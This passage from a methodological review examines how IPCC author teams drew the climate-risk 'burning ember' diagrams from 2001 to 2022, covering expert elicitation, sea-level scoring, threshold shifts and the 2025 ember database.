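The measures also overlap. The report assumes that the density of people and buildings on the coast will stay fairly stable. It still raises the atolls' density score from 5 today to 13 at 110 cm, because a higher sea endangers more of the existing people and buildings. The flooding score rises for the same reason. In the deltas, the density score stays at 4 throughout. If the atolls' density score had also stayed at its present level, their total at 110 cm would have been 45 instead of 53, one grade lower.

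This inconsistency probably arose because different people scored each kind of place. The supplement names two main authors for each, with no overlap. The city scores also account for protection differently. With a maximum response at 110 cm, the flooding score falls from 10 to 4 and the other risk scores fall too, while the points subtracted for responses stay at 3 in total. On the atolls, a maximum response changes only the subtracted points. The component scores for cities and atolls are therefore not comparable, though the totals may still be, roughly.

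The cut-offs affect the overall grade as much as the scores do. On the atolls today, three of the five risk measures get 5 points, defined as high to very high, but the overall grade is moderate. The supplement describes a separate scale for the present day, on which 30 points is very high and the atolls' 18 would fall between "moderate to high" and "high". The moderate grade fits only the 75-point scale, on which a coast where all five measures were already very high today would be graded about moderate to high.

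The supplement also has no rule for totals that fall between two grades, and the authors usually rounded them up. A maximum response takes 7 points off the atolls' total at both 43 cm and 84 cm, but the grade changes only at 84 cm. If the authors had rounded to the nearest grade, it would have changed only at 43 cm. The points are therefore a better guide than the colours to how much protection helps.

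Eight people did the scoring, without the independent rounds used for the land report. Zommers and colleagues write that several rounds would have recorded how far the scorers differed, and that the link between the total scores and actual risk still needs validating. Validation could start with the present-day scores, using past records to check whether places with more points have suffered more damage. Shishmaref in Alaska, for example, had ten floods between 1973 and 2015 that led to emergency declarations.

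### Sea level instead of temperature

The vertical axis of these embers is sea level. The 2014 Synthesis Report had already included embers plotted against sea level, carbon dioxide concentration and the speed of climate change, and Marbaix and colleagues' database records the axis variable separately for each ember. An ember can therefore use a variable other than temperature, as long as researchers can measure and project it and enough studies describe what happens as it rises.

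Sea level is a better scale than temperature for judging coastal risk because it is more directly linked to the damage and responds only slowly to warming. An engineer designing a sea wall also needs a height in centimetres. But the scores apply only to 2100, so these embers, like the 2001 diagram, cannot show how a slower change would lower the risk.

For the ocean report, Oppenheimer's team started from three sea levels and judged the risk at each. The usual method, which the land panel followed, was to start from a change of colour and estimate the temperature at which it happens. Oppenheimer's team filled in the colours between the three levels by interpolation, so no one directly judged the risk to the atolls at 60 cm.

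The IPCC reprinted the four pairs in its 2023 Synthesis Report. In the scenario where people do as much as "today", the word still refers to 2019, according to the notes published with the data (IPCC, 2024).

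## The Sixth Assessment Report, 2022: one protocol across many author teams

In its 2022 volume for the Sixth Assessment Report, Working Group II kept the five global bars and added dozens with a narrower scope. Author teams drew embers for ecosystems, human health, Africa, Australasia, Europe, North America, the Mediterranean and the polar regions, usually with one bar for each risk, such as heat deaths or water scarcity. Marbaix and colleagues found that almost 90% of all embers come from the Sixth Assessment cycle, which includes the special reports of 2018 and 2019.

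*Key Risks across Sectors and Regions*, Chapter 16 of the 2022 volume, by O'Neill, van Aalst and colleagues, reassessed the five Reasons for Concern. It adapted the land report's elicitation rather than using the ocean report's points system. Other chapter teams used versions of the same elicitation, so for the first time many groups applied roughly one procedure to risks that sometimes overlapped.

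### Eight representative key risks

The chapter teams first listed 122 key risks across their fields. Chapter 16 then sorted them into eight clusters, called representative key risks: low-lying coasts, land and ocean ecosystems, critical infrastructure, living standards, human health, food security, water security, and peace and human mobility.

The sorting is easier to follow than the similar grouping of 2014. *Key Risks across Sectors and Regions Supplementary Material*, by O'Neill, van Aalst and colleagues, describes how eight authors scored each of the 122 risks against the eight groups of 2014 and ten provisional new ones. A score of 1 meant some fit, 2 a moderate to good fit and 3 a very good fit. The scorers had to go by the chapter team's description of each risk and ignore any indirect effects they themselves expected. Two lead authors turned the scores into a proposal, which the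 Chapter 16 team revised and then discussed with 14 authors from other chapters.

About fifty authors then worked out the conditions under which each cluster would become severe, combining levels of warming, of exposure and vulnerability, and of adaptation. Some of them set numerical thresholds, which the embers have mostly lacked:

| Risk | Severe outcome | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Water scarcity | Over 1 billion people with less than 1,000 cubic metres of fresh water each per year | 800 million to 3 billion people at 2 °C |
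| Floods | Over 100 million people affected | 50–150 million at 2 °C, 110–330 million at 4 °C |
| World economic output | Lasting annual losses as large as in the worst recessions on record | Reached at about 4.4 °C with minimal adaptation |

These thresholds do not apply to the colours. "Severe" in this analysis corresponds to high or very high risk but matches neither exactly, and the panels that placed the colours did not have to use the numbers. The clusters also include risks that are severe only locally, such as the loss of sea ice for Inuit communities, while the Reasons for Concern deal with global risks.

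The eight clusters served as evidence for the five bars. Each panel received summaries of the clusters, the observed impacts and how people were already adapting. The ecosystem cluster mattered most for RFC1 (unique and threatened systems) and RFC4 (global aggregate impacts). The food, water and health clusters were important for RFC3 (distribution of impacts), and all eight were relevant to RFC2 (extreme weather).

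### How the panels worked

Each Reason for Concern had its own panel. O'Neill and colleagues name 29 people from all three Working Groups, each attached to an IPCC chapter. The organisers planned for five to seven people per panel, but they list ten for RFC1.

The organisers added a briefing at the start because of the land team's experience. Panel members watched videos and slideshows, went through the definitions, and agreed which risks their bar should cover. They were told to assume little or no adaptation, meaning scattered, local adjustments to existing practice. They also received tables of published studies, whose results the Chapter 16 team had converted to a common temperature measure, and they could add studies of their own.

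Each expert then filled in a form alone. As on the land panel, they gave a range, a best estimate and reasons for every transition, and stated their confidence in each figure. They then read each other's anonymous answers and met online to agree on the final temperatures. The exercise took four to six weeks. The 2022 panels filled in the form only once, whereas the land panel had answered privately twice before its discussion.

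Chapter 16 authors who had not taken part reviewed the results and changed none of the temperatures. The final table gives best estimates, which the land report did not, as well as minimums and maximums. The chapter's text often explains why a colour change starts or ends at a particular temperature. For example, RFC1 starts to turn yellow at 0.4 °C because researchers first detected damage to coral reefs in the 1980s, when warming was at about that level. It is fully yellow at 0.7 °C because many ecosystems had shifted their ranges by the 1990s. Most of the colours change at lower temperatures than in 2014.

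The form mixed statements about evidence with statements of probability, which the IPCC tries to keep apart. Experts had to give the lowest temperature in which they had "at least medium confidence", which describes the evidence, but their best estimate was a median, a temperature that the transition was equally likely to lie above or below. The briefing pack's glossary also defined risk as probability multiplied by consequences, although the pack's definitions of the colours are not based on that formula.

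The private round was also less useful for the broad categories than it looks. Where a bar combined several kinds of harm, each expert judged only the kinds they knew best, and the panel decided in open discussion how to combine them. An ecologist might have judged the temperatures for biodiversity loss and an economist those for lost output, but neither would have privately judged the combined bar that was published. Any difference between their figures would then reflect the different temperatures at which the two harms set in, rather than disagreement between the experts.

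### Global aggregate impacts: two ranges for one transition

The five members of the RFC4 panel placed the transition to moderate risk at 1.0–1.5 °C and the transition to high risk at 1.5–2.5 °C, both with medium confidence. They placed the transition to very high risk at 2.5–4.5 °C with medium confidence, and gave a narrower "best estimate" of 2.7–3.7 °C with low confidence.

O'Neill and colleagues attribute the lower end of the range to biodiversity loss. The ecosystems chapter had its own ember for biodiversity, which was fully purple at about 2.5 °C. One study of 115,000 common species projected that at 3.2 °C, 49% of insects, 44% of plants and 26% of vertebrates would lose over half of the area whose climate suits them. The economic evidence was much less settled, because estimates vary widely with the method and diverge further as warming increases. The living-standards team expected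 global economic losses to become severe only at around 4.4 °C. O'Neill and colleagues do not tie the upper end of the range, 4.5 °C, to any particular finding, but it is close to the living-standards team's figure. The range may therefore be wide partly because, as in 2014, one bar combines two kinds of harm that become very serious at different temperatures.

The two answers, like the land report's ranges, also suggest that experts treat confidence partly as a probability. The same five people judged the same transition from the same studies, and they gave the narrower range a lower confidence grade. Similarly, the RFC2 panel ended the transition to high risk at 1.5 °C with high confidence, but noted that it would have chosen 1.3 °C at medium confidence.

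IPCC authors could reply that a more precise statement needs better evidence. The studies might show that the transition lies somewhere in a two-degree range but be too weak to locate it within one degree. That is reasonable, but it means that readers who compare confidence levels must also compare the widths of the ranges. The transitions of RFC2 and RFC4 to very high risk both have medium confidence, yet the range is 0.7 °C wide for RFC2 and 2 °C wide for RFC4.

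It is also unclear what the narrower range describes. The chapter presents it as a range for the transition itself, but the supplement presents it as a range for the median, which the experts gave because they did not settle on a single value. If the chapter's description is right, the panel agreed that the transition probably lies near the middle of the wide range. If the supplement's is right, the experts may have disagreed by a full degree about where the middle was. A government would want to know whether the experts shared an uncertainty or had an unresolved dispute, because these are different reasons for caution.

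The diagram shows neither. The drawing software takes a single value for the midpoint of each colour change, so the authors entered 3.2 °C, halfway between 2.7 and 3.7 °C. The table behind the figure lists only medium confidence for the transition. The RFC5 panel, on large-scale singular events, gave 2.5–4.0 °C for very high risk with low confidence and declined to give a best estimate.

As in the land report, stated probabilities would have been clearer, for example a 90% chance for the wider range and a 50% chance for the narrower one. The form already asked each expert for a median, so asking for probabilities would not have been a large change.

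### Europe's embers with adaptation

The five global bars assume little or no adaptation, so they cannot show how much adaptation could reduce the risk. The Europe chapter team tried to show this. Using the literature and several rounds of collective judgment, they rated the effectiveness of individual measures as low, medium or high, then assessed how far combinations of measures could reduce a risk. According to the IPCC's *AR6 WGII FactSheet Europe*, the main diagrams for Europe show key risks under low to medium adaptation. Further embers show some of the same risks under high adaptation. Marbaix and colleagues single out the Europe set as one where stronger adaptation lowers the risk substantially. The team also split water scarcity by region, since southern Europe is much more exposed to it than central Europe.

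*Adaptation pathways for effective responses to climate change risks* (Muccione, Haasnoot and colleagues, 2024) describes how the chapter took this further. An adaptation pathway is a sequence of measures that planners could take as the world warms. The article argues that pathways can help planners even where they know little about how well the measures work. At higher warming levels the pathways can lead to "radically different futures", for example in how a coast responds to sea level rise. Measures against one risk can also worsen another, such as water scarcity.

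Each ember shows one risk, so the ember for crops under high adaptation could rely on irrigation water that is counted as saved in the ember for water scarcity. A reader who looks at several high-adaptation embers together may therefore expect more protection than Europe could achieve at once.

The Europe chapter is still the best example in the 2022 volume of how to include adaptation. It links its explanations to individual transitions, and the IPCC's *Europe Chapter 13 Supplementary Material* covers the key risks and embers in about twelve pages. But Birgit Bednar-Friedl, the chapter's first-named author, also co-wrote the article on the pathways, so that article is not an outside review. The chapter also has no high-adaptation embers for ecosystems, and there was too little evidence on how well people can help nature to adapt.

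Other teams also differed in what they meant by adaptation. Some treated SSP1, the storyline of a fairly equal and sustainable world, as a stand-in for high adaptation, but the Europe chapter based some of its low-adaptation embers on studies that used SSP1. Both choices are defensible, because adapting is easier in such a world, but people there are also less vulnerable and need to adapt less.

### The chapters without embers

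About half of the regional chapters (Asia, Central and South America, and the small islands) have no embers, though some global embers cover coastal flooding.

The Central and South America team drew a diagram for the second draft of its chapter but deleted it before publication. In its replies to reviewers, the team blamed difficulties with the elicitation. Chapter 16 still lists the chapter among those with similar assessments of individual risks, probably a leftover from the earlier draft. The paper on mountains assessed its key risks and could estimate the level of some of them, but judged the evidence too thin to draw embers.

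Leaving a bar out was sensible in both cases. In 2001 the authors had coloured parts of the diagram for which they had no data, and the mountain team refused to do that. The Central and South America case is more worrying for the method, because the obstacle was the procedure and not, as far as the replies show, a lack of research. Briefings, evidence tables, private forms and a facilitated discussion are a lot of work for volunteer authors who are also writing a chapter.

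The missing regions include some of those most at risk. O'Neill and colleagues cite two analyses that find South Asia and Africa to be hotspots where several climate risks coincide. Africa has embers, but Asia has none. For RFC3, the bar about who is harmed, the chapter cites regional embers from Africa, Europe, Australasia and North America at each step, but for Asia it could draw only on separate studies. A reader skimming the regional diagrams could easily conclude that the risks are greatest in Australia because it has many bars.

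### Would another team have agreed?

The regional embers that Chapter 16 quotes allow a rough comparison between teams:

| Chapter | Heat: high risk | Heat: very high risk | Crops or farming: high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | About 1.5 °C | 2.5 °C | About 1.5–2 °C |
| Australasia | About 1.5–2 °C | About 2.5 °C | Not quoted |
| Europe | About 2 °C | About 3.2 °C | About 2.8 °C |
| North America | Not quoted | Not quoted | About 1.5 °C |

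The order for heat is plausible, with the hotter regions reaching each level first. But the African ember combines heat with infectious disease, the European one covers heat stress and illness as well as deaths, and the Australasian one covers only deaths. For farming, North America reaches high risk at little more than half the warming that Europe does. Differences in climate and crops might explain this, or the two teams may have judged high risk differently. No team assessed both regions, so the results cannot separate the two explanations. Marbaix and colleagues have the same difficulty with Australia and New Zealand, which account for a large share of the regional systems at very high risk. They think the unusually large number of vulnerable native species may be the reason, but cannot rule out a difference in approach.

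No published account of the 2022 volume describes two teams judging the same risk separately, a test the land report also lacked. Members of the RFC panels knew the earlier bars, so their judgments were not independent of them, and the chapter describes its RFC1 transitions as "informed by" the 2014 and 2018 assessments. The panels were not fully independent of each other either, because they shared members. Rachel Warren belonged to the three-person team that ran the whole elicitation, led the RFC3 panel, and is also listed for RFC1 and RFC4. Guy Midgley is listed for RFC1 and RFC4, and Richard Betts for RFC3 and RFC5.

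Agreement between the global bars and the embers in other chapters is weak evidence for the same reason. Chapter 16 presents its placement of high risk for RFC4 as consistent with the biodiversity ember in the ecosystems chapter, but it also uses that chapter's embers as evidence for the lower end of very high risk. Three ecosystems chapter authors sat on the RFC1 panel. Kristie Ebi sat on the RFC2 panel, and the chapter cites a 2021 paper by Ebi and others that had already graded the risk of heat deaths by temperature. The authors added some references to other chapters after the elicitation, so we often can't tell whether a matching ember influenced the panel or was noticed later.

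Wildfire comes closest to a repeated judgment. The 2019 land report put very high risk above 3 °C, and the 2022 ecosystems chapter put the transition to very high risk from fire weather at 3–4.5 °C. The 2018 report on 1.5 °C of warming and the 2019 ocean report also both have an ember for mangroves, with slightly different temperatures. These results are encouraging, but in both cases the later team could read the earlier judgment before making its own.

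The published protocol has inconsistencies that would make it harder than it should be to repeat exactly. In one passage of the supplement, experts are to give four temperatures for each risk, but the form has three for each transition. A diagram of the steps describes the group discussion, like the private round, as an "independent assessment" with no discussion between experts. A new team could work out what the organisers meant from the rest of the text, but the published table, like the land report's, leaves out the experts' individual answers.

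## How the temperature thresholds moved between 2001 and 2022

Over the five assessments of the Reasons for Concern, the transitions between risk levels have mostly moved to lower temperatures. New research may be one reason, but the assessments also differed in their authors, definitions and methods. A lower threshold therefore does not by itself show that scientists had found climate change to be more dangerous.

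### Five assessments in one table

Temperatures below are in °C above the late 19th century. The 2001 team measured warming from 1990 and the 2014 team from the 1986–2005 average, so their original figures are 0.6 °C lower than those given here. The 2001 report's baseline may also differ from today's by up to 0.1 °C. IPCC authors first released the numbers behind their diagrams in 2018. For the earlier diagrams, Marbaix (2023), in *Dataset corresponding to the « Reasons for concern » about climate change impacts*, measured the colours on the printed figures. Marbaix and colleagues put the error in these measurements at about 0.1 °C.

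The table gives the middle of each transition:

| | Moderate to high, 2001 | 2007/2009 | 2014 | 2018 | 2022 | High to very high, 2014 | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFC1, unique and threatened systems | Drawn only | Drawn only | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 1.75 | 1.5 |
| RFC2, extreme weather events | Drawn only | Drawn only | 1.6 | Close to 2022 | 1.2 | – | – | 2.0 |
| RFC3, distribution of impacts | Drawn only | Drawn only | 2.1 | 1.75 | 1.75 | – | – | 2.75 |
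| RFC4, global aggregate impacts | Drawn only | Drawn only | 3.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 | – | – | 3.2 |
| RFC5, large-scale singular events | 5.5 | Drawn only | 2.6 | 1.75 | 2.0 | – | Above 5 | 3.25 |
| Average of the five | 2.85 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.6 | | | |

"Drawn only" marks a transition that the authors drew without giving a number, and a dash marks one they did not place. For 2001 and 2009 the table has only the values that Zommers and colleagues quote. The table uses the authors' median where they gave one, and otherwise the midpoint of their range. The averages from 2014 onwards are simple means of the five figures above them, using the 2022 value for RFC2 in 2018. O'Neill and colleagues restate the 2018 ranges for the other four concerns, but for RFC2 they say only that the two assessments are comparable at low levels of warming.

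The same chapter is inconsistent in two places. According to its summary, two of the 2014 bars included a transition to very high risk, but its text describes only one, for RFC1. For RFC5 in 2022, the transition to very high risk ends at 4.0 °C in the text and at 4.5 °C in the summary. Using the summary's figure would move the midpoint from 3.25 to 3.5 °C.

The best-known figure is the fall in the average moderate-to-high midpoint from 2.85 to 1.5 °C between the first two assessments. Zommers and colleagues do not give the baseline for either average. If it is the late 19th century, the four bars other than RFC5 turned red at 2.2 °C on average in 2001. If it is 1990, they turned red at about 2.9 °C, and the 2009 average becomes 2.1 °C instead of 1.5 °C.

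The thresholds fell sharply by 2009, stayed level or rose in 2014, and fell again in 2018. The 2014 average of 2.3 °C is no lower than the 2009 average on either baseline. RFC4 alone accounts for about half of the 2018 fall.

### The 2018 report on 1.5 °C

The special report that governments had requested in Paris came out in 2018. Its authors compared limits of 1.5 and 2 °C, and by then researchers had run studies designed for this comparison. Hoegh-Guldberg, Jacob and colleagues (2019), in *The human imperative of stabilizing global climate change at 1.5°C*, summarise the results of the chapter on impacts, which they had written:

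| Projection | At 1.5 °C | At 2 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Insects losing at least half the area whose climate suits them | 6% | 18% |
| Plants losing at least half | 8% | 16% |
| Vertebrates losing at least half | 4% | 8% |
| Warm-water corals lost | 70–90% | 99% |
| Arctic summers without sea ice | About one in 100 years | About one in 10 years |

Some of the other evidence was less direct. One method used the effects of the last half degree of warming to estimate the effects of the next half degree. Hoegh-Guldberg and colleagues think this probably underestimates the harm, because warming is speeding up and each increase moves plants and animals further from the conditions they are used to.

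The new studies narrowed some of the ranges. For RFC3, the change from moderate to high risk went from 1.6–2.6 °C in the 2014 report to 1.5–2.0 °C in the 2018 report. For RFC1, the change to very high risk moved from about 2.6 °C to 1.5–2.0 °C, based on research on Arctic sea ice and biodiversity. The largest move was in RFC4, where the change to high risk (red) fell from around 3.6 °C to 1.5–2.5 °C. The 2018 report cited newer economic studies and projections of extinctions and of whole ecosystems changing type. It also stressed how much ecosystems depend on insects.

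The 2018 embers stopped at 2.5 °C because the report dealt with low levels of warming. Most of the dashes for very high risk in that year reflect this cutoff rather than a judgement that the risk would stay below very high.

### Large-scale singular events: from 5.5 °C to 2 °C

No threshold moved further than the one for RFC5. The 2001 report put the change to high risk at about 5.5 °C. At the time, there was little evidence on how much warming would destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet or shut down the North Atlantic circulation.

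By 2014 the midpoint was 2.6 °C, with a range of 1.6–3.6 °C. According to Zommers and colleagues, the change since 2007 came mainly from evidence about the last interglacial, the warm period before the most recent ice age. The ice sheets lost a lot of ice then, although the world was no more than 2 °C warmer than before industrialisation. Similar warming could presumably cause such losses again. The comparison is imperfect because changes in the Earth's orbit caused that warm period, and they heated the polar regions more than the global average suggests. The 2014 team also expected the risk to grow faster in the first half of the range than in the second, which would put the real centre somewhat below 2.6 °C.

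In 2018 the IPCC moved the range to 1.0–2.5 °C, mainly because of the West Antarctic ice sheet. Much of it rests on ground below sea level that slopes down towards the interior. When warm seawater melts the ice sheet's edge, the edge retreats into deeper water, where the ice is thicker and flows out faster. This retreat, called marine ice-sheet instability, can continue even if the warming stops. New observations suggested it had already begun in parts of West Antarctica. The IPCC also considered the slowing of the Atlantic circulation, the El Niño cycle in the Pacific and the carbon uptake of the Southern Ocean.

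A year later, Hoegh-Guldberg and colleagues described the risk of tipping points as relatively low at 2 °C and as growing substantially towards 3 °C. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a system changes quickly and often irreversibly. This fits badly with a bar that is already more than halfway from moderate to high at 2 °C. They probably had other events in mind, since their examples include thawing permafrost, failing harvests in Africa and dangerous heat. If the same group can rate the risk as "relatively low" or nearly high depending on which events it counts, the choice of events matters as much as the temperature.

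The 2022 panel moved the threshold slightly back up, placing the transition to high risk at 1.5–2.5 °C, with a median of 2.0 °C. The 2018 range had begun at 1.0 °C, and Marbaix thinks the higher start most probably reflects, at least in part, how the panel assessed the ice sheets. O'Neill and colleagues were more cautious than the 2018 authors about signs of instability in West Antarctica. They give three possible explanations for the ice's retreat but could not decide between them: the instability itself, a response to warming that would stop when the warming stops, or a temporary effect of natural changes in the currents that bring warm water to the ice.

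They had firmer evidence that the ice is melting faster. Greenland lost ice more than seven times as fast in 2010–2016 as in 1992–1999, and Antarctica four times as fast. This helped them to place the change to moderate risk at 0.7–1.0 °C, with high confidence. For high risk they relied on several lines of evidence:

- Ice-sheet models agree that West Antarctica would go on losing ice after temperatures stop rising, but put the warming needed anywhere from 1.5 to 5 °C.
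- Warming that peaks at 1.5 °C would commit the world to a sea-level rise of 2.3–3.1 metres over 2,000 years, and a peak of 2 °C to 2–6 metres.
- During the last interglacial, which they now thought was only 0.5–1.5 °C warmer than the pre-industrial climate, the sea was probably 5–10 metres higher than today.
- The Amazon forest could begin to turn into savanna at between 1.5 and 3 °C.

The revised figure for the last interglacial would by itself justify starting the red below 1.5 °C, as in 2018. The ice-sheet models, with their much wider range, would justify starting it at a higher temperature. The panel's range is a compromise between the two, and medium confidence seems about right. O'Neill and colleagues do not cite the Atlantic circulation, one of the two main examples in 2001, as a reason for any of their temperatures.

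The three ranges since 2014 also overlap a good deal. Nearly all of the 2022 range lies inside the 2014 one, so the midpoint fell mainly because the authors no longer thought that high risk might begin only at 3 °C or more. The 2001 position, drawn at 5.5 °C, is far above all three.

The transition to very high risk moved even faster. The 2014 panel placed no such transition, the 2018 panel thought it lay above 5 °C, and the 2022 panel put it at 2.5–4.0 °C, with low confidence. Part of this shift may come from a different view of time. The 2017 explanation of the 2014 bars treated slow melting as a reason to expect that people could adapt. The 2022 panel judged ice loss mainly by the 2,000-year commitment and secondarily by the next century or two. Elsewhere in the chapter, O'Neill and colleagues write that harm in the distant future counts for less unless it is very large or irreversible.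 A sea-level rise of several metres is both, so this is consistent with the panel's approach, but a panel that gave more weight to the next 200 years could have left the bar red.

Research published after the IPCC chapter points to a threshold at or below the lower end of the 2022 range. McKay et al. combined models, observations and evidence from past climates to estimate the temperatures at which parts of the climate system would tip. They found that warming of about 1.1 °C is already within the lower end of some of their ranges, that several more tipping points may be triggered at 1.5–2 °C, and that many more become likely at 2–3 °C. This is consistent with a transition to red that is well under way by 2 °C, and gives some support to the 2018 assessment, which started the transition at 1.0 °C. But tipping is possible rather than likely at the lower end of a range, and a panel would still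 have to decide how much weight to give an unlikely collapse.

### Thresholds that held steady or rose

The thresholds for extreme weather (RFC2) moved the other way in 2014, to slightly higher temperatures than in the 2009 diagram. Zommers and colleagues suggest this was because the authors had clearer criteria and were more precise about temperature. The new rule that yellow requires impacts attributed to climate change probably also contributed, because scientists can detect that floods are worsening long before they can show why.

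For RFC1 and RFC3, the thresholds for moderate and high risk stayed at about the same temperatures across several reports up to 2018. New research did increase confidence in these thresholds. For example, studies between 2007 and 2014 showed how warming and ocean acidification together damage corals in the long term.

In 2022 the threshold for moderate risk for RFC3 rose by about 0.2 °C, to 0.7–1.0 °C. O'Neill and colleagues attribute the rise to a revised estimate of how much the world had warmed by 1986–2005 and to more recent impacts observed at slightly higher temperatures.

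The 2022 panel put RFC1's change to high risk at 0.9 °C, down from 1.5 °C in 2018. The new range of 0.7–1.2 °C lies completely below the earlier figure, so the panel revised the estimate rather than just narrowing it. By the panel's judgment, the risk to unique systems was already high in 2018, when it was rated moderate.

O'Neill and colleagues cite much evidence for this, including the death of half the shallow-water coral in the northern and central Great Barrier Reef in 2015–2016. Hoegh-Guldberg and colleagues had already mentioned that loss in the 2018 report. O'Neill and colleagues also cite newer findings, including the first extinctions attributed to climate change, among them a small rodent from Bramble Cay in Australia, and a 2020 study that linked falling numbers of bumblebee species to heat. These findings may have changed the panel's judgement, or the 2022 panel may simply have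 thought the coral losses more serious than the 2018 panel had.

### New evidence and the other explanations

Zommers and colleagues conclude that scientific advances, including better detection and attribution, and a broader literature explain most of the changes, but say a full answer would need more analysis than their article could offer. Several of them had placed the colours themselves, so they may have been inclined to see their revisions as a response to evidence. Marbaix and colleagues report that the IPCC gave the same explanation for the changes of roughly 1 °C between the 2014 and 2022 bars.

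The 0.08 °C increase in estimated past warming between the 2014 and 2022 reports cannot explain why the thresholds fell. The revision raises thresholds, because an impact observed in 1995, for example, is now matched to a slightly higher level of warming. It is also less than a tenth of the size of the largest shifts.

How the teams divided the temperature scale matters more. The 2001 team judged risk in three broad bands, the highest of which covered everything above about 3.6 °C. That band alone would have allowed a threshold for RFC5 well below the 5.5 °C in the drawing, although the chapter's text suggested that large-scale singular events might begin at 4.6–5.6 °C. Even measured from the bottom of that range, the threshold had fallen by 2 °C by 2014. The 2014 team worked in whole-degree steps, which could have misplaced a threshold by up to half a degree in either direction. That would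 be enough to explain the shifts in RFC2 and RFC3 between 2014 and 2022, but only a third of the shift in RFC4.

Stricter definitions do not explain the long-term fall in the thresholds either. The IPCC tightened the definitions most in 2014, when the average threshold did not fall, and left the written definitions of the four levels almost unchanged in 2022, when most thresholds were well below those of 2014. A change in the assumption about adaptation may have contributed. The 2014 bars generally allowed for the adjustments that people make without coordinated planning, while the 2022 panels assumed little or no adaptation. However, when the IPCC (2025) published the data for a diagram showing the two sets of bars side by side, it described both as assuming low to no adaptation. One study in the 2022 chapter suggests how much adaptation might matter. It found that the risk of heat deaths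 becomes high at 1.5 °C in a society that adapts poorly and at 1.8 °C in one that adapts better.

Authors can also apply the same words more strictly. RFC4 is a useful case because all three of the most recent assessments drew on projections of how many plant species would lose over half of the area whose climate suits them:

| Assessment | Plants losing over half their range | Risk level of RFC4 at that warming |
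|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 23% at about 2 °C | Between undetectable and moderate |
| 2014 | 57% at 3.6 °C | Turning high |
| 2018 | 16% at 2 °C | Halfway from moderate to high |
| 2022 | 44% at 3.2 °C | Halfway from high to very high |

On this measure, the projected harm at 2 °C got smaller between 2014 and 2018 while the colour got darker. The share for animals also fell, from 13% of widespread animals in 2014 to 8% of vertebrates in 2018. The comparison is rough, because the studies covered different species and the authors also considered other harms. The 2018 authors gave particular weight to insects, 18% of which would lose over half their range at 2 °C. That is worse than the figure for vertebrates but still below the 23% for plants in 2014, when the authors did not yet consider the risk at that warming fully moderate.

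O'Neill and colleagues found that some recent estimates of worldwide economic damage are well above those in the 2014 report. But the estimates differ too much to give a reliable range, and O'Neill and colleagues had only low confidence that the damage would be greater than previously thought. The red for RFC4 may therefore have moved partly because they set a lower standard for what counts as severe, and not only because of new findings.

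New authors could have lowered the thresholds by applying different standards. The thresholds fell most between the 2001 and 2007 assessments, and the 2007 team was almost entirely new. But turnover cannot fully explain the change in RFC4, because Rachel Warren was a lead author in 2014, 2018 and 2022 and sat on the 2022 panel for the RFC4 bar.

The contents of the categories have also changed. In 2022 the evidence for RFC5 included the Amazon forest and coral reefs as well as ice sheets. Adding a sensitive system to a category tends to lower its threshold, because a risk can be rated high on a single criterion. A threshold lowered by adding the Amazon reflects a real risk to the forest, but it is not evidence that ice sheets will collapse sooner.

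New evidence best explains the shift in RFC5 between 2001 and 2014, which is too large for the other causes to explain and has an identifiable reason. It explains the change in RFC4 after 2014 less well. The fall in thresholds between 2001 and 2009 is too poorly documented to tell whether new evidence caused it. Joel Smith and his co-authors credited better information about extreme weather and about who is most vulnerable, especially in Africa, but nobody can check how far that information moved each colour.

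### Separating the causes

An experiment could separate these causes much better than a comparison of published diagrams. One panel would judge the bars from the studies available in 2014, using the 2022 definitions and procedure, and then judge them again after reading the later studies. The difference between the two judgments would show the effect of new evidence. The difference between the first judgment and the published 2014 bars would show the effect of everything else, including the choice of people. A second panel repeating the exercise would show how much the choice of people alone matters.

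The 2014 report is a better starting point than the 2001 one, because a 2017 paper explained each of its transitions and cited the studies used. RFC4 would be the most informative bar. If a panel that had read only the older studies put the red near 3.6 °C, later research would explain most of the fall. If it put the red near 2 °C, the standard for "high" must have changed.

The main difficulty is that climate experts cannot forget what they have learned since 2014. An expert who has seen the Great Barrier Reef bleach repeatedly will read an old projection of bleaching differently. The organisers could recruit scientists from neighbouring fields who know how to read the studies but have not followed the IPCC's work, though these outsiders may misread them. They could also remove the names of species and places from the evidence tables, but this would leave out much of what makes a loss serious.

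Zommers and colleagues describe no experiment of this kind in their review of the causes. Marbaix and colleagues considered a much smaller step, redrawing the old bars with the current estimate of past warming, but decided against it because the new bars would hardly differ from the originals and might confuse readers. They also point out that the correction requires knowing which temperature measure each underlying study used, which may be impossible to find out years later.

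## Calculating with colours: the 2025 database of all embers

Before 2025, anyone who wanted to compare embers had to gather them from separate reports, supplements and data files. In January 2025, Marbaix and colleagues published a database of every ember that IPCC authors have drawn since 2001, most of them from the reports of 2018 to 2022. They used 121 of the embers to calculate the typical level of risk at each temperature. To do this, they had to convert the colours into numbers, which required assumptions about details that the coloured bars don't specify.

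### What the database contains

Users can look up where each transition starts and ends, its midpoint if the experts gave one, its confidence level, and the chapter the ember comes from. The Climate Risks Embers Explorer website shows embers from different reports side by side, and researchers can download the whole collection as one file.

The written explanations are much less complete than the numbers. Some chapter teams had explained particular transitions, while others discussed a risk at length without referring to the diagram. Marbaix and colleagues therefore described only a selection of embers, including the Reasons for Concern, and invited scientists who had worked on the reports to add more. They also left the 2018 ember for the open ocean's uptake of carbon out of their calculations because the data for one of its transitions appear inconsistent. Three embers from the 2019 land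 report, including the one on the nutritional quality of food, appear only as numbers in a supplement, not in any IPCC figure.

The embers are spread unevenly across the eight clusters of key risks that the IPCC defined in 2022. Ecosystems have 54 embers and infrastructure has six. This is partly because the authors divided some subjects more finely than others. The ocean, for example, has separate bars for cold-water corals, abyssal plains and sea-floor vents.

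Several ocean embers also needed converting because IPCC authors had graded the risks against sea-surface warming, which is slower than average global warming. The IPCC converts sea-surface warming to global warming by multiplying it by 1.44. Observations from the 20th century suggest a factor of about 1.25, while climate models give values up to about 1.5. A risk that turns high at 2 °C of sea-surface warming therefore appears at 2.9 °C of global warming with the IPCC's factor, but at 2.5 °C with the observed one. Marbaix and colleagues kept 1.44 because the embers rest mainly on model projections. They suspect that it is too high for coastal waters, which would make coastal risks look smaller than they are, but they do not expect this to change the overall results much.

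### From colours to an average

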